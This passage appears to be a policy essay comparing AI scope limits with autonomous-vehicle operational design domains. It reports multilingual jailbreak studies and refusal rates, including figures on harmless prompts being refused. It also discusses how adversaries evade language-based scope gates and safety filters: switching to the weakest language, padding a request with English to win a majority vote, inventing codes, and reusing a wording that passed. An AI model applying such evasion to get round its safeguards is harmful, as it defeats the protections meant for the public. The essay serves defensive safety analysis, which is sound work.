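Dialects make language names unreliable. In *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) asked volunteers to label lines of web text in 109 language varieties. Where several people labelled the same line, they agreed about 97% of the time, so most text is not ambiguous to people who know the language. But of the 2,043 lines that received two different labels, 1,218 had labels for two kinds of Arabic, often because one volunteer chose the general name and another a specific variety. *OpenLID-v3* (Fedorova, Arefyev and colleagues, 2026) explains that a recent version of OpenLID merged eight Arabic dialects into one label to deal with a similar confusion. That is sensible for sorting web pages, but a scope gate built on the tool could not separate a dialect in which the developer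 had tested refusals from one in which it hadn't.

Spelling also varies, because many people type Russian, Hindi or Arabic in Latin letters and follow different conventions. When Tichý and Libovický converted text in five Slavic languages from Cyrillic to Latin letters, the scores of three of the four tools fell from near-perfect to zero.

People also mix languages within a message. If a developer treats the set of languages in a message as one attribute of the domain, then $L$ languages give

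$$2^L - 1$$

possible values. Eight tested languages give 255 values, of which only eight are single languages. The developer can still write a short rule that covers all of them, such as "every word belongs to one of the eight". What the developer lacks is evidence about the other 247 combinations, unless there is some reason to think that a refusal which works in English and in Spanish also works in a mixture of the two.

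The set of possible codes has no natural limit. A user can invent one and explain it in the same message, for instance by giving every chemical the name of a fruit. Nobody could have listed that code beforehand, because it did not exist until the user wrote it.

A developer can avoid much of this problem by listing only what is inside the boundary. A specification that allows dry weather and light rain excludes hail and volcanic ash without naming either. Similarly, a developer could allow standard written English and Spanish and exclude everything else. This removes the need to list every exclusion, but the gate then has to recognise when a message is none of the permitted things, and language identifiers have traditionally been poor at that. Fedorova and colleagues report that the previous version of OpenLID assigned any text to one of about 200 languages, even if it was computer code or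 in a language the tool had not been trained on. Ligurian, a regional language of north-western Italy, became a "trash bin" for such text. The new version has a label for text that isn't language, and the researchers also discard low-confidence labels.

Fixing the list in advance can work well when the texts are predictable. *Robust Language Identification for Romansh Varieties* (2026) describes a classifier that separates six varieties of Romansh, a minority language of Switzerland, with 97% average accuracy on the kind of text it was trained on. A gate can therefore tell closely related varieties apart, but a public chatbot's users will not keep to six varieties or one kind of text.

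### A photographed letter in two languages

Software can tell a photograph from a text file without understanding either, so modality seems much easier to check than language. But the file type doesn't identify everything in the file. A photograph can show a page of writing, a voice recording can be in any language, and a video can include speech and subtitles in two different languages. The survey *Beyond Monolingual Assumptions* (2025) lists work on toxic memes among its examples of mixed-language research, and a meme is usually a picture with words on it.

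Suppose a tenant in Berlin uses an AI *agent*, a system that carries out a task in many steps and opens files along the way. She types a request in English for it to go through a folder of scanned post and put every deadline in her calendar. One file is a photograph of a handwritten letter from her landlady, in Turkish with German terms for the service charges and the notice period. The agent's developer declares support for English, German and Turkish, and for text and images. The developer has tested the agent's refusals on typed text in all three languages, but on photographs only when the writing in them was English.

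A check on the tenant's request finds typed English, and a check on the file finds a photograph. Both are inside the declared scope. Either the agent's own model or a separate text-recognition program, which may read Turkish poorly, must transcribe the handwritten letter before a check can identify its language. Any mistakes in the transcript carry over to that check. It might return "Turkish", since most of the words are Turkish, or "Turkish and German" if it works word by word. Both answers are also inside the declared scope.

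The letter has passed every check, but the developer has no evidence about how the safeguards work on it. This can happen because each condition limits one attribute at a time, as in Shakeri's definition. Three languages and two modalities make six combinations. The specification accepts all six, but the tests covered only four.

Vehicles can have this problem too. A company that has tested its cars on rainy days and dry nights knows less than it might think about how they perform on rainy nights. The remedy is to write conditions for each combination, which is easy when there are only six. For an AI system with eight languages, their mixtures and four modalities, there would be 1,020 combinations, not counting inputs that combine modalities, such as a photograph with a voice message attached.

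The tenant never sent the letter as a message. The agent opened it halfway through the task, so a gate that checked only her request would have missed it. The gate therefore has to check every file, web page and search result as the agent opens it. Once the agent has summarised the letter in English in its own notes, any later check finds ordinary English text.

### How well software identifies languages

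Language identification is close to solved for clean, complete sentences. *MixLID* (Hong, Jang and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that identifies 110 combinations of language and script with 99.8% accuracy on a standard set of translated sentences. But the inputs that matter for a scope gate are often shorter and messier.

Text length makes a large difference to language identification. In *Improving Language Identification for Code-Switched Utterances with Integer Linear Programming*, Radoła, Crego and Yvon (2026) examined GlotLID, a tool that covers about 2,000 languages. It assigned the correct language an average probability of 0.98 when given a full sentence, but only 0.31 when given a single word. It also misidentified "i the same lady how u doing" as Norwegian.

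The researchers trained a replacement partly on single words and combined it with a method that looks for the best overall assignment of words to languages. They tested it on messages and transcripts in ten languages, counting an answer as correct only if it gave exactly the right set of languages. Their most balanced version was correct for 54% of mixed-language texts and 88% of single-language ones. Another version was correct for 67% of the mixed texts but only 4% of the single-language ones, because it nearly always reported two languages. Neither version would make a dependable gate.

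MixLID's results on mixed text are the best evidence that this will improve. The tool labels each word separately, and it labelled 93% of words correctly on average across eleven language pairs, compared with 34% to 72% for three older tools. It was trained partly on examples from the same collection as the test, which may have helped, but it did equally well on a second collection with three pairs. It labelled 94% of words correctly in Turkish mixed with German. At that rate, it would mislabel about twelve words if the landlady's letter had 200, and handwriting would probably increase the errors.

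Whether 94% accuracy per word is enough for a gate depends on how the gate treats a single word labeled as an excluded language. Suppose it blocks any message containing one. Even with 99% accuracy per word, if every error pointed to an excluded language, a legitimate 100-word message would get through only $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, of the time. (Real errors cluster, so this is only a rough guide.) The developer would therefore have to tolerate some of these words. If the gate allowed 10%, a 200-word message could contain 20 words in an untested language, which is enough for a complete request.

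Real web text also lowers the scores. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues compared eight tools using F1, which combines the share of a tool's labels that are correct with the share of each language's text that it finds. GlotLID scored 96.5% on clean translated sentences and 68.6% on their web text, counting only the languages it covers. Every tool scored 75% or lower on at least one test set. MixLID, a later tool, reaches 97% accuracy on the languages it covers in the same web text, but its F1 is 86% when every language counts equally, so it does worse on some of the smaller ones. Dialects also remain difficult, even with a new method in *What Language is This?* (2026) that raised F1 on one dialect test from 53% to 72%.

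A developer could instead have the language model identify the input language. In Ortiz Suarez and colleagues' comparison, GPT-5 scored 91.8% on 76 widely supported languages, close to GlotLID's 93.5%. Across 1,351 languages, GPT-5 scored 70.3% and GlotLID scored 90.0%. OpenAI has since released much stronger models, so the gap may well have narrowed. GlotLID's lead may also be inflated, because for many rare languages both its training text and the test text come from the Bible.

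### A sensor that reads the sender's message

Even a more accurate scope gate would differ from a rain sensor in an important way, because a passenger can't change the sensor's reading by rewording a taxi request. A typical rain sensor shines infrared light at the inside of the windscreen and measures how much comes back. That amount depends on the water on the glass, not on where the passenger is going or why.

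A scope gate has nothing comparable to measure, because its evidence is the message itself. Writing the same request differently can therefore change the gate's reading. This can happen innocently, as when a Russian speaker with only a Latin keyboard types Russian in Latin letters. Someone could also do it on purpose. MixLID, for example, labels each word, then labels the whole text by majority vote. If a gate used that rule, a 20-word request in Amharic followed by 30 words of English small talk would count as English, and the model could still read the Amharic.

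The gate may also need some of the model's own abilities. A rain sensor works without being able to drive, and an ordinary language check can be similarly simple, since letter patterns are usually enough and Amharic has a distinctive script. But a gate can only recognise a request written in a home-made code, or in faint handwriting at the edge of a photograph, if it can decode roughly what the model decodes. A weaker gate must either let through what it can't read or block all of it. Blocking is safer, but it also catches misspellings, product names and computer code.

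Developers could look for signals from outside the message, as Waymo does with weather data. An account's country, a phone's language settings and a user's keyboard layout can indicate which languages to expect, but they are much weaker evidence than a rain gauge. Many people in Addis Ababa write to chatbots in English, users can change most of these settings, and none of them reveals the language of a letter that an agent finds in a folder. Outside signals can also arrive too late, as the alert did in Atlanta.

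File type is the best counterexample to all this. A developer that has no evidence about images can switch off image uploads, and the model will receive none. The check depends on the file's format, so text inside a photograph cannot bypass it, and renaming the photograph as a text file would only give the model a string of meaningless characters. The developer can also switch off uploads about as quickly as Waymo responded in San Antonio, where it changed the limits for its whole fleet in a day. A developer willing to exclude a modality completely therefore has a clear boundary that the system can detect reliably. The difficulty returns with any modality that stays open, since typed text alone admits every written language and any code a user can type.

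Vehicle sensors also make plenty of mistakes. Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026), in *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, tested whether general-purpose AI models could recognise 232 kinds of road feature and driving condition, using ten clear photographs of each. The best result was 73%, which the researchers, several of them at Volkswagen, considered too low for a sensor on board a car. The models they tested, such as GPT-4o, are now well out of date, and newer ones might do better. The researchers also warned against false alarms, because a car that stops needlessly in dense traffic is a hazard. San Francisco had this problem when a power cut left Waymo cars standing in the streets, as Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) notes.

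By these percentages alone, language identification performs no worse than road sensing, and it may perform better for common languages. But a sender who finds a wording that the gate misses can keep using it, whereas storms don't adapt to a rain sensor.

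## Conditions that nobody chooses and inputs that an adversary chooses

Because weather doesn't respond to a car's weaknesses, a manufacturer can count how often each condition occurs and weight each hazard by its frequency. European law allows this. In a footnote to its rules for driverless vehicles, the European Commission suggests an indicative target of one death per ten million hours of operation, based on accident data for buses, coaches, lorries and cars. A fleet of 1,000 robotaxis, each driving 5,000 hours a year, would take two years to reach ten million hours.

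The target covers all driving conditions together, so a rare condition can be quite dangerous without adding much to the total. If hail fell during one driving hour in a thousand, and the death rate in hail were ten times the target, hail would account for only 1% of the permitted deaths.

This works as long as the cars' weaknesses don't change how often each condition occurs. People probably order more taxis when it rains, so a robotaxi fleet may drive a larger share of its hours in the rain than weather records would suggest. Riders aren't choosing those hours because the cars brake badly on wet roads, and the company can measure the difference and adjust its figures.

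The Commission requires manufacturers to show that the vehicle doesn't increase risk compared with a manually driven one in each safety-relevant scenario, not only on average. A robotaxi that was safer than human drivers overall but more dangerous to cyclists at junctions would fail that requirement.

### Average and worst-case failure rates

A developer could treat languages as a manufacturer treats weather. If everyone writes in their own language, the earlier formula for tested and untested languages extends to any number of them, with $q_i$ as language $i$'s share of harmful requests and $p_i$ as its failure rate:

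$$R_{\text{avg}} = \sum_i q_i\,p_i$$

If the senders instead pick whichever language works best for them, the shares drop out and only the highest failure rate matters:

$$R_{\text{max}} = \max_i p_i$$

Here is an invented example with three languages.

| Language | Share of harmful requests | Failure rate | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 95% | 1% | 0.95 points |
| Less common | 4.9% | 2% | 0.10 points |
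| Rare | 0.1% | 30% | 0.03 points |

The developer could truthfully report an overall failure rate of 1.08%. An adversary who writes only in the rare language succeeds 30% of the time, and over five independent tries the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - (1 - 0.3)^5 \approx 83\%$$

The adversary doesn't need to speak the rare language, since translation software is free.

The average is also a poor guide to what the developer should fix. Halving the failure rate in the common language would lower the average from 1.08% to 0.60% but make no difference to the adversary. Cutting the rate in the rare language from 30% to 2% would lower the average only to 1.05%, but the adversary's chance of success over five tries would fall from 83% to about 10%.

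A test set that mirrored real use would probably not reveal the problem either. One in 1,000 requests would be in the rare language, and the model would refuse that one 70% of the time.

Some senders of harmful requests aren't trying to defeat anything. A teenager who asks in Swahili about a dangerous diet probably writes in Swahili because he speaks it. If $a$ is the share of harmful requests that come from adversaries who choose the weakest language, the overall failure rate is

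$$R = (1 - a)\,R_{\text{avg}} + a\,R_{\text{max}}$$

In the example, adversaries would account for half of all failures once $a$ reached about 3.5%.

The 83% figure assumes that each try is independent of the others, which is only roughly true. A 30% failure rate is a share of requests, so it could mean that a model always complies with the same 30% and always refuses the rest. Resending a refused request would then achieve nothing. There is some evidence that certain requests are easier to get answered than others. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) tested three models on 480 adversarial prompts in English and Hausa, and 64.8% of the 1,440 responses were unsafe. If the models had failed independently of one another, all three would have given unsafe responses to at most 27% of the prompts, but they did so for 41.7%.

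Changing the language helped the adversary modestly in that study. Of 259 cases in which a model responded safely in English, 35 (13.5%) became unsafe in Hausa.

Later tries can also be more effective because they build on the earlier conversation. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that models were about 71% more vulnerable after five turns in English than at the first turn, and up to 195% more vulnerable in long non-English conversations. So the true chance over five tries could be above or below 83%, depending on the request and on how the adversary uses the earlier answers.

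### A scope gate that stops 95% of inputs

Suppose the developer in the example declares only the two more common languages and adds a scope gate that stops 95% of inputs in any other language. Taken at face value, that figure means 5% of the adversary's requests in other languages reach the model, which complies with 30% of them, so 1.5% succeed. The failure rate in the less common of the two declared languages is 2%, so an adversary would do better to switch to that language, and the gate would have cut the worst case from 30% to 2%.

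However, the 95% is itself an average over the inputs in a test. If $s$ is the share of the adversary's inputs that pass the gate, the success rate is $s \times 30\%$. For inputs like those in the test, $s$ is 5%. But an adversary can keep reusing a wording that has passed once, which brings $s$ close to 100% and the success rate back to nearly 30%.

An adversary may find such an input quickly. If one in twenty forms of writing gets past the gate, an adversary who tries forms at random will need 20 attempts on average and has a 95% chance of finding one within 59 attempts. The adversary can then reuse that form until the developer changes the gate, and can tell other people what worked.

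The developer has some ways to make this search harder. Text that passes the gate may be difficult for the model to understand, which would lower the 30%. If the gate's rejections look the same as the model's refusals, the adversary can't easily tell which one to work on. Sending 59 odd messages from one account might also alert whoever monitors for abuse. The developer would have to measure separately how much effort these obstacles add, using testers who are trying to get past the gate.

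Published scores for similar filters should be read with the same care. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues*, present a detector that recognises attack prompts in many languages. It reached an F1 score of 98.5%, and an average of 97.1% on languages it had not been trained on. They built their prompt collection by translating English prompts and keeping the translations that preserved both meaning and effect. The results are excellent for prompts of that kind, but they don't measure what share of attack prompts the detector would catch from someone who had spent a week probing it.

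A safety filter's score can fall even when no adversary is trying to lower it. In *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025) trained small filters on one model's responses to detect unsafe ones. The best F1 was 89% on that model's responses to ordinary harmful requests, but 68% on five other models' responses to the same requests.

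### The weakest language is not always the rarest

People usually assume that safeguards are weakest in *low-resource languages*, those with little text available for training and testing models. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, contains plenty of support for this assumption. It reports a 2023 finding that harmful requests translated into low-resource languages succeeded against GPT-4 79% of the time, compared with less than 15% for high-resource languages. It also includes a 2026 study of 12 Indian languages in which safety declined steadily as resources did.

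Atil and colleagues published less clear-cut results in November 2025. They tested six models in ten languages, ranging from English, Spanish, German and Chinese to Bengali, Swahili and Telugu. In each language, they used 200 harmful requests from one standard collection and 520 from another, first unaltered and then under two kinds of attack, called A and B here. GPT-4o judged whether the responses were unsafe. Native speakers checked a sample of 100 responses in every language except Swahili, for which the researchers had not yet found a speaker.

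English was the safest language overall on unaltered requests but the least safe under attack A. Averaged across the six models and the 200 requests, the failure rate under attack A was 58% for English and 29% for Telugu, the lowest of the ten languages. Under attack B, Bengali was the weakest language at 71%, while English (59%) and Telugu (54%) were both among the safer ones. High-resource languages were therefore clearly more vulnerable under attack A, but there was no simple pattern under attack B.

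Atil and colleagues suggest that models may be better at interpreting an unusual prompt in a language they know well, without being correspondingly better at refusing it. Their scoring could also contribute, because it counted only unsafe responses and left out invalid ones. A model that produced nonsense in Telugu would therefore look safe. Nonsense is of little use to an adversary, but the model hasn't refused, and this protection may disappear when the next model learns better Telugu.

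The weakest language also depends on the model. These are the failure rates under attack B, again on the 200 requests.

| Model | English | Average of ten languages | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 28% | 82% (Bengali) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 24% | 48% (Swahili) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99% | 87% | 99% (English) |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 100% | 91% | 100% (English) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 85% | 98% (German) |
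| Llama 3.1 70B | 48% | 68% | 92% (Turkish) |

A developer who had tested Sonnet 4 against this attack only in English would have measured a failure rate of zero. On the same requests, the model failed 45% of the time in Chinese and 44% in Turkish, both widely spoken languages. An adversary wouldn't have to know which language was weakest, because trying each of the ten languages once would have succeeded about 95% of the time if the tries were independent. The real figure would be lower, since some requests are harder than others in every language.

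The failure rate in a given language also depends on the attack. GPT-4o failed on only 5% of requests in Turkish under attack B, its best result in any of the ten languages, but on 54% under attack A. The adversary picks both the language and the attack, so the relevant failure rate is the highest across all combinations of the two. No test can include attacks that nobody has thought of yet, so the highest rate a developer has measured is only a lower limit on the true maximum.

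The researchers also tried a defence in which extra instructions prompted the model to check itself. It worked very well for GPT-4o on average. Their figures imply that the mean failure rate across the ten languages under attack B fell from 28% to about 4%, and in nine of the languages the rate was 3.5% or less. In Bengali it was still 25%. By the average, this defence removed six-sevenths of the problem, but an adversary who could choose Bengali would still succeed a quarter of the time. (With Llama 3.1 70B, the defence backfired in English and raised the failure rate from 48% to about 85%.)

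Lemofouet and colleagues wrongly summarise this paper as evidence that low-resource languages remain more vulnerable to both attacks. A developer who relied on their summary might put all the extra testing into Swahili and Telugu and miss Turkish.

All six models are now well out of date, and results from October 2026 are more encouraging for at least some models. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports how often translated harmful prompts succeeded against eight open models. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model failed on at most 0.6% of prompts in any of nine of the paper's languages, including Albanian and Bulgarian, and OpenAI's gpt-oss failed on at most 2.4%. An adversary gains very little by choosing the language against models like these, so a developer who gets the failure rate this low in every language has much less reason to worry that an adversary can choose it.

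Other models in the comparison did worse. Olmo-32B failed on 25.8% of prompts in Albanian and 25.1% in Bengali, but on only 7.8% in Amharic, its lowest rate across the nine languages. Llama-70B failed most often in Bengali, at 14%, and a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model failed most often in Basque, at 10.3%. Translated prompts are also a fairly mild test, so low failure rates on them don't guarantee low rates under a determined attack.

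### How the tester changes the rate

The testers' skill also affects the results. Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, tested ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Grok with conversations in Afrikaans, Kiswahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu. The average failure rate was 59.8% in automated tests and 75.8% when native speakers did the testing. The increase was 20 points in Afrikaans but only 1 point in Kiswahili. Marx and Dunaiski attribute the difference to translation quality, so a low failure rate in an automated test may partly reflect bad translation.

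This would be a strange result for a vehicle, because a more skilful meteorologist might measure rainfall more accurately but wouldn't make the rain heavier.

Studies also define failure differently, which makes their rates hard to compare. *Minionese* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, counts an attack as successful whenever the judging software doesn't classify the answer as a refusal, even if the answer is useless. It also reports each result as a change from English, which it treats as a model's safest language. That baseline is sensible for unaltered requests, but under attack A the assumption would have been backwards for Atil and colleagues' six models.

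Most tests are still simpler than the attacks they are meant to represent. According to *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026), tests that use a single English message substantially underestimate how vulnerable models are.

There is less evidence about modality. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026) tests four leading multimodal models in English and Mexican Spanish, with and without images. It follows an English-only study by Van Doren and Ford, who found that the effect of adding images varied by model. The 2026 paper also cites work by Derner and Batistič in which failure rates rose substantially when harmful requests arrived as images in lower-resource languages.

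If language and modality interact like this, a developer needs a failure rate for each language-modality pair. Adding a well-protected pair can lower the average failure rate but not the maximum. Extending a model to new languages and input channels therefore gives an adversary more to choose from, even if every addition is safer than average.

### Vehicles have adversaries too

One objection is that people attack cars too. Someone could alter a speed-limit sign with tape, broadcast false satellite signals so that a car mistakes its position, or stand in front of a robotaxi to stop it from leaving. These people choose when and how to act. If the operational design domain still works for cars despite them, it is not clear why the analogy should fail for AI.

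Vehicle regulators handle attacks mainly outside the operational design domain. The European Commission requires manufacturers to protect the driving system from unauthorised access under a separate set of rules, the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025). It applies to ordinary cars as well as driverless ones, and it defines cyber security as protection from cyber threats to a vehicle's electrical or electronic components. Vehicle law therefore already makes a distinction like Khlaaf's between safety and security.

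Regulation 155 requires a manufacturer to carry out an "exhaustive" risk assessment, protect the vehicle against the risks it finds, and test those protections before approval. The approval authority then tests a sample of the protections itself, concentrating on risks rated high in the assessment. The regulation sets no permitted rate of successful attacks, such as a number per hour.

After the car is on sale, the manufacturer must keep monitoring for new threats and attacks, deal with them within a reasonable time, and report to the authority at least once a year. The certificate for its security management lasts no more than three years, and the authority can withdraw it. These rules make sense because one newly discovered weakness could make a rare attack common, so nobody can estimate the frequency of attacks from past records.

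An annex lists the threats that every manufacturer must consider. They include false satellite-positioning messages, interference with sensors, a few messages faked to look like a road full of vehicles, and manipulation of sensor data, for instance by holding a magnet near a gearbox sensor. Altered road signs and people who block the road aren't on the list, although UNECE also requires manufacturers to consider "any other relevant risk". Tape on a sign doesn't touch the car's electronics, so it is doubtful whether it counts as a cyber threat.

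Such cases may belong with ordinary safety analysis instead. Under the Commission's rules for driverless vehicles, manufacturers must analyse both reasonably foreseeable misuse by other road users and intentional tampering with the driving system. A pedestrian who blocks a robotaxi for fun seems to fit the first category. Vehicle law does separate safety from security, but not completely.

Regulation 155 also has gaps. In April 2026, the United Kingdom proposed changes because the regulation doesn't define how to manage risks from companies that operate automated vehicles, as GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2026) reports. The regulation covers a manufacturer's suppliers, but an operator is the manufacturer's customer. If an attacker broke into an operator's computers, the vehicles might accept unauthorised requests from those computers. Under proposed guidance for the new UN rules on automated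 driving, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, reports of cybersecurity problems would have to align with Regulation 155 wherever it applies. The two sets of rules seem likely to remain separate.

### A difference of kind or of degree

The formula for mixed senders also applies to cars, where $a$ would be the share of driving hours in which someone is trying to cause a failure. That share is presumably tiny, so nearly all the risk comes from the average, and a manufacturer can treat attacks as a supplement. For harmful requests to a model, $a$ is probably much larger, because every sender has already asked for something harmful and switching languages takes a few seconds. In the invented example, an $a$ of 3.5% was enough for adversaries to cause half the failures.

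On this view, the difference is one of degree and can even disappear. If a hacker found a way to send false commands to a whole fleet at once, $a$ would jump from almost 0 to nearly 1 and the crash statistics would be worthless. Car makers therefore have a good reason to adopt security rules that don't depend on averages.

A better argument for a difference of kind concerns what the adversary controls. Many of the protections in Regulation 155 separate authorised inputs from unauthorised ones. For example, cars must verify that the messages they receive are authentic and unaltered. A false satellite signal can fail such a check, and it may also disagree with the car's cameras and wheel sensors. But the adversary of a public chatbot is usually a customer with a valid account who types into the same box as everyone else. The adversary's messages are authentic, so the system can only check their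 content, which the adversary wrote.

Road vehicles face adversaries too, since anybody can put an object in front of a camera. But a person who tapes over a speed-limit sign has to go there, can be seen doing it, and affects only the cars that pass. Someone attacking a model can do it from home and try again immediately. Stopping a robotaxi also affects only one vehicle, whereas instructions for making a weapon can be copied indefinitely after a single successful attack. For that sort of harm, even the highest failure rate per request understates the risk, so the safety case needs to include the probability that at least one attempt will succeed among all those attackers are likely to make.

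The difference is mostly one of degree, but it is large enough that a safety case for a model can't use the same metric as one for a car. A developer arguing that a model resists misuse should report the highest failure rate that skilled testers could find, without weighting it by how many people speak the language in which they found it.

This applies only to misuse. Plenty of harm from AI models is accidental, and the comparison with weather suits that kind of harm quite well. A patient who asks about a dose in Amharic isn't looking for a weak spot, so a hospital can reasonably count how many of its patients write in Amharic and estimate how many will get bad advice. An average across languages would still hide unequal risks, because patients who write in the model's weakest language face its failure rate every time they ask. For them, the Commission's requirement that a vehicle be safe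 enough in each scenario is a better guide than its target for deaths per hour.

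## Competence beyond the declared scope

Meta declared the scope of its Llama 4 models unusually clearly when it released them in April 2025. NVIDIA's *llama-4-scout-17b-16e-instruct* (2025) reproduces their *model card*, the document in which a developer describes a model's training, intended uses and tests. The card lists twelve supported languages, including Arabic, English, Hindi and Vietnamese. Meta puts any use "in languages or capabilities beyond those explicitly referenced as supported" out of scope. In a note to that clause, Meta adds that *pre-training*, the first and largest stage of training, included 200 languages.

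A Llama 4 model may therefore understand many of the other 188 languages, but Meta gives no evidence about how safely it behaves in them. The analogy's fourth premise is that a system outside its domain does not keep working at full ability with less protection. Llama 4's card suggests that a model might do so, although a list of languages can't show whether protection is weaker in the others.

### What Meta and Anthropic declare

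Meta lets developers who build products on Llama 4 *fine-tune* the model (train it further on their own examples) for other languages if they comply with its licence and use policy, but they are then responsible for doing so safely. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* repeats this permission but, unlike the card, describes the twelve languages as supported "for text to text applications". This leaves it unclear whether Meta also supports using the model to read a photographed letter in Vietnamese.

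Llama 4's image support has a similar gap between what Meta tested and what the model was trained on. Meta tested the model's understanding of up to five images at once, and developers who want to use more must do their own testing. But *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent survey of Meta's public materials, reports that pre-training used up to 48 images per prompt and that Meta saw good results with up to eight after later training. A sixth image is therefore outside the declared scope but well within the range used in pre-training.

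Nothing in the model enforces these limits. Meta suggests a *system prompt* (a developer's standing instructions to a model) that names the twelve languages and tells the model to reply in whatever language the user speaks. The prompt doesn't tell the model to decline other languages, so a developer who copies it declares a scope without enforcing it.

Even so, anyone who needs Amharic can see from the card that Meta doesn't support it. The card is less informative about safety in the twelve supported languages. Meta describes multilingual safety tests and says specialists in several languages took part in adversarial testing, but it publishes no failure rates for any language.

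Anthropic has taken almost the opposite approach with Claude. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes Claude as multilingual and says that it typically replies in the user's language. The card warns that output quality varies by language, but it lists no supported languages and excludes none. Read literally, that is the unlimited domain of a level 5 vehicle. However, Anthropic publishes more measurements than Meta.

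| | Llama 4 (April 2025) | Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Declared languages | 12, with all others out of scope | No list |
| Declared modality limits | Text and images in, with up to 5 images tested; text and code out | Text output only |
| Evidence of wider ability | 200 languages in pre-training | 94.0% average on a knowledge test in 42 languages |
| Evidence about refusals | Tests described, no rates published | One combined rate for 7 languages |

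Both developers have evidence of ability in far more languages than they have published refusal results for. Claude's 42-language test consists of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, in languages including Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa. Fable 5.1 averaged 94.0%, so it could have scored below 50% in at most five languages and must be fairly capable in at least 37. Anthropic reports how the model handles harmful requests in seven languages.

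### Why ability can outlast protection

This difference follows from how developers train models. In pre-training, a model learns to predict text, using about 40 trillion *tokens* (words or pieces of words) in the case of Llama 4 Scout. According to *The Llama 4 Herd*, the training data included at least a billion tokens in each of more than 100 languages. The model doesn't have to learn chemistry separately in every language, because much of what it learns from English or Chinese text carries over to questions in other languages.

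Refusals come mostly from later training, in which developers show the model harmful requests and suitable replies. This training uses far less data than pretraining, and someone has to write, generate or translate the examples. Refusals also carry over between languages, but they may not carry over as well as knowledge of chemistry does.

The result depends on both. Let $r$ be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses in some language, and $u$ the share of its remaining answers that are accurate enough to be of use to the sender. The chance that a harmful request gets a useful answer is then

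$$H = (1 - r)\,u$$

Here are three invented cases.

| Language | Refused ($r$) | Useful if not refused ($u$) | Useful harmful answers ($H$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well known and well protected | 99% | 90% | 0.9% |
| Barely known and poorly protected | 40% | 2% | 1.2% |
| Well known but poorly protected | 40% | 80% | 48% |

In the second case, the fourth premise roughly holds, because the model's lack of knowledge prevents most of the harm that its refusals would otherwise have to prevent. The premise fails badly in the third case. A developer who looked only at refusals would see no difference between the two cases. The formula also implies that the same weakness in refusals can become more dangerous in a later model, because a model with better Amharic will have a higher $u$.

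A car's camera in fog is closer to the second case. The car uses the same images to follow its lane and to brake for pedestrians, so fog impairs both at once. A model, however, can lose its refusals in a language while still giving competent answers.

### Learning a language from the prompt

A user can also extend a model's competence after release by teaching it something in the prompt. Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues tested this in *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (2023), using Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers in Indonesian New Guinea and almost no presence on the web. They gave models a word list, some translated sentences and material from a Kalamang grammar, then asked for translations.

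The translations were scored with chrF, a 0-to-100 measure of how many short character sequences a translation shares with a reference version. The best results were 45.8 from English into Kalamang and 44.7 in the other direction. A person who had learned from the same materials scored 57.0 and 51.6.

Models at that time could process only part of the book at once. Llama 4 can process all of it, and Meta included this test in the model card. With half the book in its prompt, Llama 4 Maverick scored 54.0 into Kalamang and 46.4 out of it, within about five points of the human learner in both directions, though the test conditions may have differed in detail. With the full book, its score into Kalamang fell to 50.8, and its score out of Kalamang rose only slightly, to 46.7.

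In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (2024), Aycock and colleagues found that nearly all the improvement from giving models a grammar book came from its translated example sentences, and hardly any from its explanations of grammar. This makes little difference to the models' range of competence, since a user can supply examples as easily as explanations.

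Meta's own model card reports a model working in a language that Meta doesn't support. No list of languages drawn up at release could include every language that users might teach a model. Vehicles have no equivalent, because a passenger can't make a car better at driving in snow by giving it written instructions.

Teaching a model a language from a grammar book, however, seems a laborious route to misuse. A model with a translation score of about 50 is far from being able to explain chemistry reliably in Kalamang, and an adversary can get a translation into Swahili or Amharic for free. Invented codes take much less effort to teach, so they are a more realistic route to misuse.

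### Plain requests in 23 languages

The strongest recent evidence that protection does weaken comes from *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026). They tested three open models in 23 languages, with 572 harmful prompts and 500 harmless ones in each language. The harmful prompts were ordinary requests, without the added attacks that raised failure rates so much in Atil and colleagues' tests. They grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. Ten languages had more than 1% each, seven had between 0.1% and 1%, and six had less than 0.1%.

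The three models refused an average of 87.9% of harmful prompts in the high-resource languages, 78.9% in the middle group and 43.9% in the low-resource group. They refused only 9.8% of harmless prompts in the low-resource group, so they were still responding to requests in those languages.

The averages hide large differences between models. Each cell below gives the share of harmful prompts refused, with the share of harmless prompts refused in brackets.

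| Language | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 22.9% (9.0%) | 86.2% (1.0%) | 38.6% (0.8%) |
| Amharic | 4.4% (5.4%) | 72.7% (14.4%) | 9.8% (7.0%) |
| Burmese | 29.5% (8.4%) | 54.9% (3.8%) | 40.2% (8.0%) |
| Khmer | 31.1% (7.0%) | 74.3% (5.4%) | 44.8% (5.2%) |
| Sinhala | 41.4% (11.6%) | 67.0% (5.8%) | 40.9% (4.8%) |
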